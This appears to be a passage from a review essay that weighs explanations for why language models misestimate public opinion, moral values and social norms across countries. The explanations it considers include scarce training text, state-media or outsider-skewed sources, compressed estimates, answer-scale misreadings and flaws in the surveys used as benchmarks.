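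All ten models in the erasure study named Nigeria far too rarely, but OPT and BLOOM fitted Nigerian tweets about as well as the average tweet (0.22 and 0.06). The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that a model can rarely mention a country and still predict its people's English reasonably well. India may be closer to the reverse, since models name it often enough to avoid erasure in most cases but fit its tweets poorly. Knowledge of a country therefore consists of separate abilities, which don't all rise and fall together with the number of mentions.

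### Recall of facts, country by country

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) was the first large test of factual recall by country. It tested 20 models from 2023 on 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, for about 200 countries. It scored each answer by relative error, the gap between the answer and the true figure divided by the larger of the two. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest error were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income.

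The use of relative error is unlikely to explain most of the gap in accuracy between income groups, though it could widen it. The same absolute error produces a larger relative error when the true value is small. A guess that is 0.2 tonnes too high for carbon emissions per person has a relative error of 0.5 if the true value is 0.2 tonnes, but only about 0.01 if it is 14. Poor countries have low emissions, and emissions were among the statistics with the widest gaps. But when one of the models could search the web, its gap between income groups shrank from 0.15 to 0.02, even though its average error was still 0.231.

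A more serious puzzle is that the World Bank publishes these figures for nearly every country, in the same tables. Moayeri and colleagues think that the amount of training data plays a large role, but they point out this difficulty and leave the cause open. Research on how models store facts suggests a plausible answer. A table row pairs a country with its figure only once, and a model may need a thousand such co-occurrences to learn the fact. News stories, textbooks and quizzes often repeat the population of the United States, while few texts outside the tables give the population of Chad.

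Later benchmarks mostly show the same pattern with other kinds of fact. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4.1, on news events in 22 countries. Accuracy was up to 41 percentage points lower for other countries than for the United States, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the worst. Accuracy rose with the size of a country's economy (a rank correlation of 0.73) but hardly at all with its population (0.15). *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that models also check claims from richer regions more accurately.

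The most recent large test, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, October 2026), has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the songs nominated for an award in certain years. It covers 34 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Models score higher for listing more of the correct items and fewer wrong ones. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 out of 100. Giving models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer raised scores by 34 to 65 points, so the main difficulty was recalling the facts rather than arranging them in a list.

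The models did worst on Africa and Asia, as the scarcity view would suggest, at least for Africa. But outside the United States, most models scored highest on South America, ahead of Europe, which is much richer, so the results do not fit a simple division between rich and poor. South America's high score also seems strange given how little data comes from there. It was the source of less than 0.2 percent of the data in a 2024 audit of text, speech and video datasets, cited in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025).

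There are two possible explanations for South America's score. North American questions make up 78 percent of the benchmark, so the South American sample is small and a few easy topics could raise its score. The annotators also chose popular subjects with tables on Wikipedia, and people anywhere can write about a famous South American singer or football club. Answering a question about award nominees takes text about the continent, but that text can be written elsewhere. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute the ranking to uneven training text but did not count that text, so South America remains an unexplained exception.

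### Facts are easier to write down than opinions

The main objection to explaining opinion error this way is that people write facts down but often keep their opinions to themselves. Every text that gives Angola's capital gives the same city, so each repetition strengthens the same connection in the model. But Angolans disagree about their government, most of them have never published anything about it, and the training text may not contain a single sentence that states their average view. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations out of their study partly because these have no single answer to count. The evidence on factual recall shows that models store rarely mentioned facts weakly and guess from more common patterns, but not that their opinion estimates will be worst for the same countries.

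Some public opinion reaches the training text as fact, in the form of poll results. If models struggle to recall a poor country's unemployment rate, they should struggle even more with a survey figure that two newspapers printed once. Where no poll exists, a model has to rely on scattered remarks. A country with few texts about its capital probably has even fewer about its people's views on the courts.

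This reply is convincing about storage but less so about error, because a model can do well without having stored anything about opinion in a country. It may work out a good estimate from the country's religion, income or neighbors. Or it may fall back on the common pattern and be right, because the country happens to be ordinary. As with Claude's climate estimates, the error then depends on how unusual the country is. A simple formula adds the effect of scarce text. Suppose that a model's estimate is a blend of the true share, s, and the common pattern, c, where w is the weight on the truth and grows with the text about the country. Then

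estimate = w × s + (1 − w) × c, and absolute error = (1 − w) × |s − c|.

For two equally obscure countries with w = 0.5, the model's estimate falls halfway between true support and the common pattern. If the common pattern is 50 percent, the estimate is off by 1 point where true support is 52 percent and by 15 points where it is 80 percent. Scarce text should therefore produce large errors mainly where opinion is unusual. Nobody has yet tested this prediction with actual counts of text.

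## The case that what is written, and by whom, matters more than how much

The blend formula treats all text about a country as a guide to the truth, but some of that text is misleading. Suppose that it suggests a share t, which may differ from the true share s. With w again as the weight on that text and c as the common pattern,

signed error = w × (t − s) + (1 − w) × (c − s).

As text accumulates, w approaches 1 and the error approaches t − s, which is zero only if the text is accurate. In the next table, true support for a policy is 50 percent and the common pattern is 60 percent.

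| What the text about the country suggests | Estimate with little text (w = 0.2) | Estimate with plenty of text (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (accurate) | 58 | 52 |
| 80 percent (skewed) | 64 | 76 |

More text cuts the error from 8 points to 2 if the text is accurate, but raises it from 14 to 26 if the text is skewed. People who think authorship matters more than volume are claiming that the text is skewed for many real countries.

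Text can be skewed because a government controls the press or because outsiders wrote most of it. A model can also apply a pattern from one place, such as a link between schooling and happiness, to people somewhere else. There is evidence for all three problems, though only some of it compares models with surveys.

### Where the government controls the press

If a government stops newspapers from criticizing it, little criticism gets into the text that models learn from. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) reports six studies that follow this process from training text to finished chatbots. Most of the work is about China.

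Researchers searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text in many languages, for runs of five words that also appear in news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is only 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents but roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. State media therefore makes up a much larger share of the text most relevant to political questions than of Chinese text in general.

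Companies rarely publish the training text of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media and checked whether it produced the second half. The models did so 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. It is hard to see how they could do this without having trained on state media or copies of it.

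The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, extra training on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. If the training had made no difference, the figure would be about 50 percent. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

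This experiment is the best evidence that the content of text matters, because the researchers changed the text themselves. But it probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary training, because the model was trained on them last and in one block, whereas a developer would normally scatter them among billions of other pages.

The researchers then put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of cases. The result was the same for questions that real users had asked chatbots, and the researchers found a similar pattern for Russia and North Korea.

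The last of the six studies covers 37 countries whose dominant language is spoken mainly there. Models gave answers more favorable to the government in the local language than in English where the media are less free, but similar answers in both languages where the media are free. In some cases in the freer countries, the local-language answers were slightly less favorable. The team ran its original audits in 2023 and 2024, and later found the same pattern in newer models.

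A correlation across 37 countries can't show that censorship is the cause. Some of the less free countries also have languages with little text online, so the amount of text may matter too. But a shortage of text is a poor explanation for China, because people write so much about it.

The six studies scored how favorable a model's political answers were. None of them checked a model's estimates of public opinion, such as the share of Chinese people who trust their courts, against surveys. State media in the training text might make a model overestimate that trust. But survey respondents in China follow the same media, and some may give interviewers cautious answers. If the survey also finds very high trust, the skewed text could bring the model's estimate closer to the survey result. A researcher who asks for these estimates in English will see only whatever part of the effect carries over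 from Chinese.

A free press can lead a model to rate a country too low. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) compares six models' ratings of countries with the World Press Freedom Index, used here as the expert view. It reports that the models differed from the experts mainly on countries with more press freedom, which they underrated. If scarce data were the cause, the errors should be concentrated in less free countries, since free countries tend to be rich and well documented. A likely reason is that journalists in free countries write constantly about threats to the press, while journalists elsewhere often can't. A model that learns from this coverage would then underrate the freer countries. The benchmark is again not public opinion, but models could make the same error about trust in parliament or satisfaction with the police.

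### Nations as outsiders describe them

People who write about their own country mention ordinary views and habits in passing. Foreign writers are more likely to cover a country when something unusual happens there, and they choose what will interest their own readers. If models learn about some countries mainly from foreign writers, their estimates of public opinion there should differ from survey results in a consistent direction rather than at random.

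*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind in models' estimates of moral values. It compares the estimates with people's answers to a questionnaire about six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. An early version of the study used answers from 93,198 people in 48 countries, and the version published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences used answers from 90,802 people.

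*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer each item on a scale from one to five. They asked every question ten times, collecting 103,680 answers, and ran similar tests with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro. The researchers adjusted the human survey results to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

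The OpenAI models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about moral questions overall, and underestimated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. To measure the size of the error over all six values together, the researchers used

distance = √[ Σ (m − s)² ], summed over the six values,

where m is the model's average for a value and s is the survey's. The distance was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

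Zewail's team calls this stereotyping, and compares it to the way people credit their own group with more virtue than other groups. Another possible explanation is that the models compress the differences between countries. Suppose that moral concern averages 4.2 in Nigeria and 3.6 in Canada, and that a model answers 3.9 for both. It has underestimated Nigeria and overestimated Canada by 0.3 each, without favoring either. If the model put Nigeria below Canada, that would be stronger evidence of stereotyping, because compression alone can't reverse the order.

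The results for single values are harder to explain this way. According to Dolan, the models underestimated how much people value purity and equality in most countries, especially in less Westernized regions. Pulling every country's estimate toward the true average would leave the overall level unchanged, so something else must have made the models guess low almost everywhere. One possible cause is that the people who write most of the text on the internet don't say much about purity. This error would be larger where more people hold the value strongly but seldom write about it in the text that models learn from.

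Zewail and colleagues also checked whether the questionnaire or the use of English had produced the pattern. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and asked the models the same questions in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. A different questionnaire, about values such as bravery and family loyalty, gave the same pattern in 63 countries. The study still has limitations. The main survey recruited people online, so its participants may be more educated and better connected than others in their countries. People in some countries may also be more inclined to choose the high end of any scale, which would look like stronger moral concern. The newest of the OpenAI models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

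If text causes these leanings, a model's views of nations should depend more on its sources than on its developer's nationality. *Do language models favor their home countries?* reports how four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, rated world leaders and countries. DeepSeek rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above China's Xi Jinping, and gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings of any country. Its developers drew its text from Common Crawl, where about 46 percent of documents are in English and less than 6 percent are in Chinese. When the researchers asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and China rose.

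But DeepSeek also rated Xi higher than the three Western models did, and its training text may not be the only reason. Its reasoning about how to rate him routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and its answer then left them out. That looks like a rule from the developer. The press freedom ratings also suggest that developers have an influence, or at least don't rule it out. Five of the six models rated their home country's press more favorably than their general habits would predict, by about 9.5 points for Google's Gemini and 8 for GPT-4. Mistral, from France, was the exception and rated France too low.

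Companies also train chatbots on human feedback to make them polite and safe, which could change how the chatbots describe nations. Mohammad Atari, one of the moral-values researchers, told Dolan that the errors probably come from both the training text and this feedback. In the state-media experiment, the researchers added only text, so the changes they found can be attributed to it. No one has run a similar experiment on moral values, so we don't yet know how much of the models' error about those values comes from outsiders' accounts.

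### Patterns carried over from other places

A model can misjudge a country even if nobody has written anything false about it. Suppose it has learned from thousands of articles that educated people are happier. A description of a graduate in Ethiopia resembles descriptions of graduates elsewhere, so the model may predict that educated people are happier there too, whether or not they are.

In a follow-up to their study of life satisfaction, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether models extend findings in this way. They invented the findings so that no model could have learned them already. OpenAI's o3 wrote fake research papers that linked one odd thing to higher life satisfaction and another to lower satisfaction. In one of four scenarios, the papers linked listening to unicorn voices every day to higher satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction.

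Between these two, the researchers placed five statements that the papers never mentioned, using a program that scores how similar two texts are to set the order. The statements ranged from hearing messages from mythical beings, close to the unicorn end, to keeping an ancient dragon as a pet, close to the dinosaur end.

1. Put the fake papers in the model's prompt.
2. Take the profile of a real survey respondent and add one of the seven statements, so that the person also keeps a dragon, for example.
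3. Ask how satisfied this person is with life.
4. Compare the answer with that of the same model without the papers, and with that of a model given fake papers about something unrelated.

The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B fell gradually from the good end to the bad one. If the models had used the papers only for the two things the papers were about, the five statements in between would have made no difference. The slope reversed when the researchers swapped the two findings, and the unrelated papers produced no slope. Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned the same way, but so slightly that its answers didn't clearly differ from those it gave without the papers.

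The size of the experiment is uncertain. Pataranutaporn and colleagues give both 400 and 300 prompts per statement in different parts of the preprint. The published article also gives two totals, 2,800 prompts per model in its results and 8,400 in its methods. The smaller total matches 400 prompts for each of seven statements in one scenario, and the larger matches 300 prompts for each statement in all four scenarios.

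The researchers' conclusion that models rely on similar wording instead of understanding seems too harsh. A person who believed the paper about unicorn voices would reasonably expect messages from mythical beings to be good for people too. The experiment does show that models extend a finding, to varying degrees, to similar cases without any evidence about those cases. It doesn't show how often this leads to mistakes about real countries, because the findings were all fictional, none concerned a country, and the models received them in a prompt rather than in training.

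The survey data give a better idea of where real mistakes occur. Most of the models greatly overstated the link between schooling and life satisfaction, which is weak once income, health and similar traits are taken into account. They also gave too much weight to the importance people place on democracy and exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health reduce satisfaction. They gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom in their lives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that models overrate schooling because public discussion so often treats it as a mark of success. People have already written a great deal about education and happiness, so if this explanation is right, the mistake doesn't come from a lack of text, and more of the same kind would strengthen it.

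A model that exaggerates the link between a trait and a survey answer can make larger errors in some countries than in others, even if it exaggerates the link equally everywhere. Suppose that a university degree adds 0.2 points to life satisfaction, but a model has learned that it adds a full point. Suppose also that 40 percent of adults have a degree in a rich country and 5 percent do in a poor one. Degrees then account for a difference of 0.07 points between the two countries' averages (0.2 × 0.35), but the model predicts 0.35. If its average for the rich country is right, its average for the poor one will be 0.28 points too low.

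In the real data, however, the models' guesses for Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya were too high. The link with schooling would lower those guesses, so it can't cause the errors and may even hide part of them. The links that models underestimate are more likely causes. Where many people feel that they have little freedom, a model that underestimates the link between freedom and satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. A model that underestimates the link with income can also overestimate the satisfaction of the poorest people in a poor country.

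The idea of borrowed patterns is therefore a more convincing explanation of how models judge people with particular traits than of why they misjudge whole countries. Even after the researchers accounted for traits, most of the real difference between countries was missing from the models' guesses.

### Can volume and authorship be told apart?

Countries that appear little in training text also tend to have few people writing online, so foreigners probably write much of what exists about them. If a model misjudges public opinion in Chad, the cause could be that there is too little text about the country or that foreigners wrote too much of it, and comparing rich countries with poor ones can't show which. Comparing countries by press freedom doesn't help much either. Atari suggests that models may estimate moral values more accurately where the press is freer, and gives the Netherlands and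 Sweden as examples, but both countries are also rich and almost entirely online.

This objection is serious for most of the evidence from moral values, but weaker for the evidence from state media. China has an enormous amount of text, much of it by Chinese authors, yet models still describe its government differently in Chinese and in English. Local authorship is part of the problem here, because text by local authors is more useful than text by outsiders only when the local authors can write what they think.

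Comparing topics within the same countries also helps separate the explanations, because the total amount of text about a country is the same for every topic. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that models were more accurate about how societies judge vulgar behavior than about other everyday norms. This may be because people discuss cultural differences over vulgarity more openly. The benchmark comes from convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit, but their averages follow those of representative surveys on other questions, such as belief in God.

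That result is evidence against the *total* amount of text as the cause, but not against the amount of *relevant* text, since people also write more about topics they discuss openly. The same study found smaller errors for more developed societies, as the scarcity view predicts. If "how much" means how much people have written about the views in question, the two explanations make the same prediction for many countries. They differ only where relevant text is plentiful but misleading, as with Chinese state media or popular beliefs about schooling.

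Researchers could adapt the state-media experiment to test the cases in between. They could train two copies of one open model on documents about public life in Nigeria, one on documents by Nigerian writers and the other on the same number by foreign reporters. They could then score each copy's estimates of public opinion against Afrobarometer. If both copies improved equally, the number of documents would explain the improvement. If the copy trained on Nigerian writing improved more, authorship would matter even when the amount of text is the same.

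## The case that much of the pattern comes from measurement and from how models guess

A model's errors can be larger in some countries than in others even when it has learned the same amount about all of them, so a large error doesn't have to come from scarcity or skew, where a model has learned too little about a country or the wrong things. If its estimates stay close to one figure everywhere, they will be furthest off where opinion is unusual. The format of the question and faults in the benchmark survey can add further differences between countries. On this view, models may well judge public opinion badly, but the countries with the largest errors aren't necessarily the ones where information is missing.

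### Why compression alone creates regional error

Suppose that a model centers its estimates on 50 percent and keeps only 0.3 of each country's true distance from that center. If the true share in a country is s, then

estimate = 50 + 0.3 × (s − 50), and absolute error = 0.7 × |s − 50|.

For a country at 55 percent, the estimate is 51.5, an error of 3.5 points. For a country at 80 percent, the estimate is 59, and the error of 21 points is six times as large, regardless of how much people have written about either country.

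This is the blend formula from the scarcity account, except that the weight on the truth is 0.3 for every country instead of growing with the amount of text about the country. Both versions predict large errors where opinion is unusual, so the size of the errors can't show which is right. That depends on whether the weight is lower for poorly documented countries.

Where a model centers its estimates also matters. In the next table, true opinion averages 50 percent across countries, but one of the two models centers its estimates on 60 percent.

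| True share | Model centered on 50 | Error | Model centered on 60 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 21 | 51 | 31 |
| 55 | 51.5 | 3.5 | 61.5 | 6.5 |
| 80 | 59 | 21 | 69 | 11 |

With the higher center, the country at 80 percent becomes much easier to judge than the one at 20, even though the model is equally insensitive to both. Neighboring countries often have similar opinions, so a shift like this can make a whole region look hard to judge.

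Something close to this happened in the climate study by Powdthavee and Geiger. In the average country, the share of people willing to pay was 28.7 points higher than people believed. This gap was 44.3 points in Guinea and 12.6 in France. Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates implied an average gap of only 14.2 points, and its implied gaps barely tracked the real ones across countries (a correlation of 0.15). A model that assumed a gap of 14.2 points everywhere would be off by 30 points in Guinea and by less than 2 in France. It would also be close in Pakistan and Thailand, which are much poorer than France but had gaps of 16.7 and 12.0 points. Of the four models, Gemini was the worst at distinguishing large gaps from small ones, yet its error rose most steeply as income and internet use fell, which had looked like the clearest evidence of missing information.

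### A test with recent models

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* does more than the opinion studies to separate unusual countries from poorly known ones. In its benchmark survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate various behaviors, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in various situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for 150 combinations of behavior and situation. The differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey (43 to 49 percent).

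After the researchers removed each society's overall offset, the models' errors were clearly smaller in more developed societies, with correlations from −0.52 to −0.77. But two features of the survey ratings accounted for most of this: how unusual a society's pattern of ratings was, and how widely its average ratings varied across the 150 scenarios. When the researchers added both to a regression, the coefficient on development shrank to between −0.17 and 0.15, and for two of the four models it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

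Compression explains why unusual societies have larger errors, but not why societies with less spread in their ratings do. Within a society, the models' ratings varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much from scenario to scenario as people's did. Suppose a model rates one behavior +2 and another −2 in every society. It is off by 0.5 on each behavior where people rate them +1.5 and −1.5, but by 1.5 where people rate them +0.5 and −0.5. People's ratings had less spread in less developed societies, so the same exaggerated answers produced larger errors there.

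However, this adjustment may remove too much. Spread and development are so closely correlated (0.71) that a regression can't cleanly separate them, so part of the effect attributed to spread could be due to development.

A more direct test is to estimate the weight in the formula. The researchers measured how far each society's rating differed from the average, and how much of that difference the model's estimates reproduced. A value of 1 would mean all of it, and 0 none.

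| Model | West | Latin America | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

None of the models has a lower figure for Africa than for the West, and all of them have a higher figure for Asia than for the West. This is hard to reconcile with the simple scarcity account, which predicts lower figures for Africa because scarce text would leave models with a weaker grasp of African norms than of Western ones. These models are also far more capable than those in most of the opinion studies.

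This evidence is not decisive, for two reasons. First, random error in the survey averages lowers all these figures, perhaps more in the West, where societies are closer to the average and there is less real difference to detect. Second, the questions concern manners rather than politics or well-being. Models could estimate attitudes to flirting as accurately in Ghana as in Germany and still estimate trust in the courts less accurately in Ghana.

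### Whether compression is itself a sign of ignorance

A defender of the scarcity account can reply that ignorance would produce this compression, since someone who knows nothing about Benin will guess something near the world average. The results of the norms study can't rule this out, as its researchers accept. The models may lack information about particular societies, or they may have it and fail to use it when they produce a number. But a general habit of avoiding extreme numbers isn't the cause, because the models' ratings varied too much between scenarios.

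Some of the narrowing in models' answers seems to come from later training rather than from a lack of text. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which uses World Values Survey data from 12 countries, reports that training a model further to make it helpful and safe reduces the variety of its answers, and that training it on survey answers reduces the variety again. The best of the models trained on survey answers kept only half of the spread found among real respondents. Such training doesn't remove any text about a country, so the loss probably comes from how the model uses what it has learned.

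Unlike studies that find compression, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that models exaggerate how much people's answers depend on the groups they belong to. They simulated respondents with two Claude and two Llama models, then compared how much of the variation in answers group membership explains among simulated and real people. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67 percent among simulated ones. They report a similar exaggeration for countries, using 16 questions from the World Values Survey in 63 countries.

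This result conflicts less with compression than it seems to. The share of variance that country explains depends both on how far apart the countries are and on how much people within each country differ. Suppose the variance between countries is 1 and the variance within them is 9, so country explains 10 percent of the total. If a model halves the distances between countries, the variance between them falls to 0.25. If the model also cuts the variance within countries to 0.25, country explains 50 percent of the total, even though the countries have moved closer together.

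Small samples can also exaggerate how much of the variation country explains. Chen and colleagues simulated about 91 respondents per question for the World Values Survey, or one or two for each of the 63 countries. With groups that small, random answers would make country appear to explain (63 − 1) / (91 − 1), or about 69 percent, of the variation if the calculation included every country. This effect almost disappears in the figures for real people, which come from about 92,000 respondents. The American results are more convincing because they involve far fewer groups. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), which scores the differences between simulated countries as a percentage of the real ones, also warns that resampling small simulated samples tends to increase the apparent differences. Its method flags countries where a model produces less than half or more than one and a half times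 the real difference.

### What the name of a country contributes

Wang's European study changed one part of the prompt at a time, which shows where a small model's estimates come from. It compared the estimates with the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, using 42 questions on 12 subjects, including trust, immigration, health and religion. With the full backstory, the median between-country correlation for Qwen 2.5-7B was 0.44. The correlation exceeded 0.5 for 20 questions and 0.7 for nine.

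A single correlation across all questions and countries is much higher, at 0.82, but most of that figure reflects differences between questions. A model can raise the correlation by giving larger numbers on a scale from 0 to 10 than on one from 1 to 4, which takes no knowledge of any country.

Wang then removed and added parts of the backstory.

| What the prompt told Qwen about the respondent | Median between-country correlation |
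|---|---|
| Sex, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country | 0.52 |
| Sex, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| The full backstory of 20 variables, including country | 0.44 |

The country label accounted for almost all of the improvement. None of the other information gave a consistent improvement, and adding either political views or the block covering education, work and income lowered the correlation. Wang concludes that the label acts as a "country-level assumption", a single expectation tied to the country's name that stays the same when the model is given more information about the person.

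Putting the wrong country name in respondents' backstories confirmed that the model used the name. On questions whose scale runs in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The correlation without a name was still well above zero because the rest of the backstory contains clues to the country. A simple program could identify the country from those remaining details 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for always guessing the same country.

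The model captured some of the difference in trust between countries such as Finland and Bulgaria, but almost none of the differences between people within a country. Within a country, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.028, while an ordinary regression on five traits reached 0.210. Wang reran the same prompts and found that 95 percent of the variation the model had produced within countries was random.

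The two kinds of accuracy also ranked the countries differently. The model's averages over the 42 questions followed the survey's more closely in Switzerland (a correlation of 0.91) than in Israel (0.75), but its individual answers were more accurate in Israel (0.077 against 0.014). In 232 of the 435 pairs of countries, the country that ranked higher on one measure ranked lower on the other. If a shortage of text about some countries limited everything the model could do there, the same countries should rank near the bottom on both. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, though, because individual accuracy was so close to zero everywhere that the ranking based on it may be mostly noise.

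Wang's experiments can't show whether a model's assumption about a named country is knowledge or stereotype. A model could rank Finland high on trust because it has learned from survey reports or because people often describe Finns as trusting, and both would produce the same correlation.

### When the answer scale reverses the ranking

For 11 of the 42 questions, the correlation was negative, meaning the model tended to rank countries backwards. The most negative correlations were for questions about letting gay people live as they please (−0.82) and adoption by same-sex couples (−0.73). Taken alone, these results might suggest that the model was badly wrong about where Europeans accept homosexuality.

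The answer scale was mostly to blame. On the first of these questions, the survey uses 1 for strong agreement and 5 for strong disagreement. Respondents hear the full question and see a card that labels the answers, but for most questions Wang's prompt gave only a range of numbers, such as "Scale: 1-5". A model that takes 5 to mean full agreement will give the most tolerant countries the highest numbers, which mean intolerance on the survey's scale. Thirteen of the 42 questions have a reversed scale, including 10 of the 11 on which the model ranked countries backwards.

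To test this, Wang took 22 of the questions and stated in words what the two ends of each scale meant. With numbers only, adding the country label improved the ranking of countries on ordinary scales and worsened it on reversed ones. With the words, the label improved the ranking on every ordinary scale and on eight of the ten reversed ones in the main analysis. When the prompt included the full backstory, the median correlation over the 22 questions was 0.65 with the words and 0.32 in a run with numbers only. Llama showed the same effect. So the models already had a roughly correct order of countries, which the numeric format had hidden.

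Misreading a scale can also make a model's errors larger in some countries than in others, even if it judges opinion in all of them equally well. Suppose the true average on the homosexuality question is 1.5 in a tolerant country and 3 in a divided one. A model that judges both countries perfectly but reads the scale backwards will answer 4.5 and 3, so it will be off by 3 points in the tolerant country and exactly right in the divided one. This could partly explain why Wang found several Western European countries among the worse estimated.

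Other changes of format also have large effects, though the evidence doesn't show whether they differ by country. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asked the same simulated people to tick the options that applied to them and, separately, to give a probability for each option. Asking for probabilities reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points on two sets of American questions. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on World Values Survey questions, 14.3 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed, and 22.6 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error in the climate study was about 5 points, so a change of format can make a difference as large as the errors researchers are trying to explain.

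### Small differences between European countries, and a better guess

To compare countries, Wang put every question on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged Qwen's absolute errors. The average error was 0.19 overall and ranged only from 0.16 to 0.22 across countries. On a scale from 0 to 10, Qwen's average error was 1.6 points in the best country and only 0.6 points more in the worst.

Most of the error was shared across countries. Qwen's answers were too high on average in all 30 countries. When Wang removed each question's constant offset, the part of the error that was the same in every country, the median error fell by about 64 percent. Ignorance about a particular country, such as Slovakia, can't explain that shared part.

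The remaining differences look like compression. With the full backstory, the model's country averages varied only 0.28 times as much as the real ones. The model overestimated by an average of 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. Finns report much more trust and satisfaction than Bulgarians do, so a model that gives high and nearly equal answers everywhere will be closer to the truth in Finland even if it has no better information about that country.

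*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) also found that a model can capture some of the differences between countries even when its estimates are wrong on average. For one of three survey outcomes, Claude's estimates were too low on average across the 27 countries of the European Union, but they reproduced a substantial part of the differences between those countries.

Wang compared Qwen with a method that uses no language model. For each country, the method takes the average survey result of the other countries in the same region.

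| Method | Median between-country correlation | Median error (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with the full backstory | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Average of neighboring countries | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Region combined with national income | 0.62 | 0.052 |

The neighbors' average was closer to the true level than Qwen's estimate on 41 of the 42 questions. Its advantage in ranking was less certain, since Qwen reached 0.52 with the country label alone and two identical runs typically differed by 0.06. Without the constant offset, Qwen's median error would be about 0.064, only slightly worse than that of the neighbors' average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen, which had no survey results to work from. But it shows that European opinion is quite predictable from a few rough facts, so a large error there reflects how the model produces its estimates more than the limits of what anyone could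 know.

The same comparison would make studies of poorer regions more informative. A country that differs greatly from its neighbors is hard to predict with any method. If a model's error is large in Ethiopia and the average of its neighbors is just as far off, Ethiopia may be unusual. If the neighbors' average is accurate and the model isn't, it becomes more likely that the model lacks knowledge about Ethiopia.

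### Errors in the surveys themselves

All these studies treat the survey result, s, as the truth. If t is what people really think and m is the model's estimate, the measured error is

m − s = (m − t) + (t − s).

A model that estimates people's real views exactly will therefore appear wrong by t − s. Suppose half of a country's people trust their president, but 70 percent tell an interviewer they do, because some are afraid to say otherwise. A correct estimate of 50 percent counts as a 20-point error, while a model that repeats published polls gets a perfect score. Repressive countries are often poor and have little written about them, so errors caused by guarded answers could be mistaken for errors caused by scarce text. The size of the effect of guarded answers is unknown because nobody has the true figures.

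Governments also limit what surveys can ask. In the Gallup survey behind the climate study, interviewers could not ask people in Myanmar, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates whether their government should do more about global warming.

Surveys miss people in every country, and they don't always miss more in poor ones. Gallup's interviewers stayed out of areas that were too dangerous, which would affect poor countries more. But they mostly telephoned people in rich countries and visited homes in poor ones, and the median response rate was 9 percent by telephone and 65 percent in person. If people who refuse to take part have different opinions from those who agree, the results from rich countries could be less reliable than those from poor ones.

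The survey used in the everyday norms study reached an even narrower group, with students making up 70 percent of respondents in the average society. But this seems to have made little difference to the result. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its estimates with students' answers only, the average correlation across societies rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.
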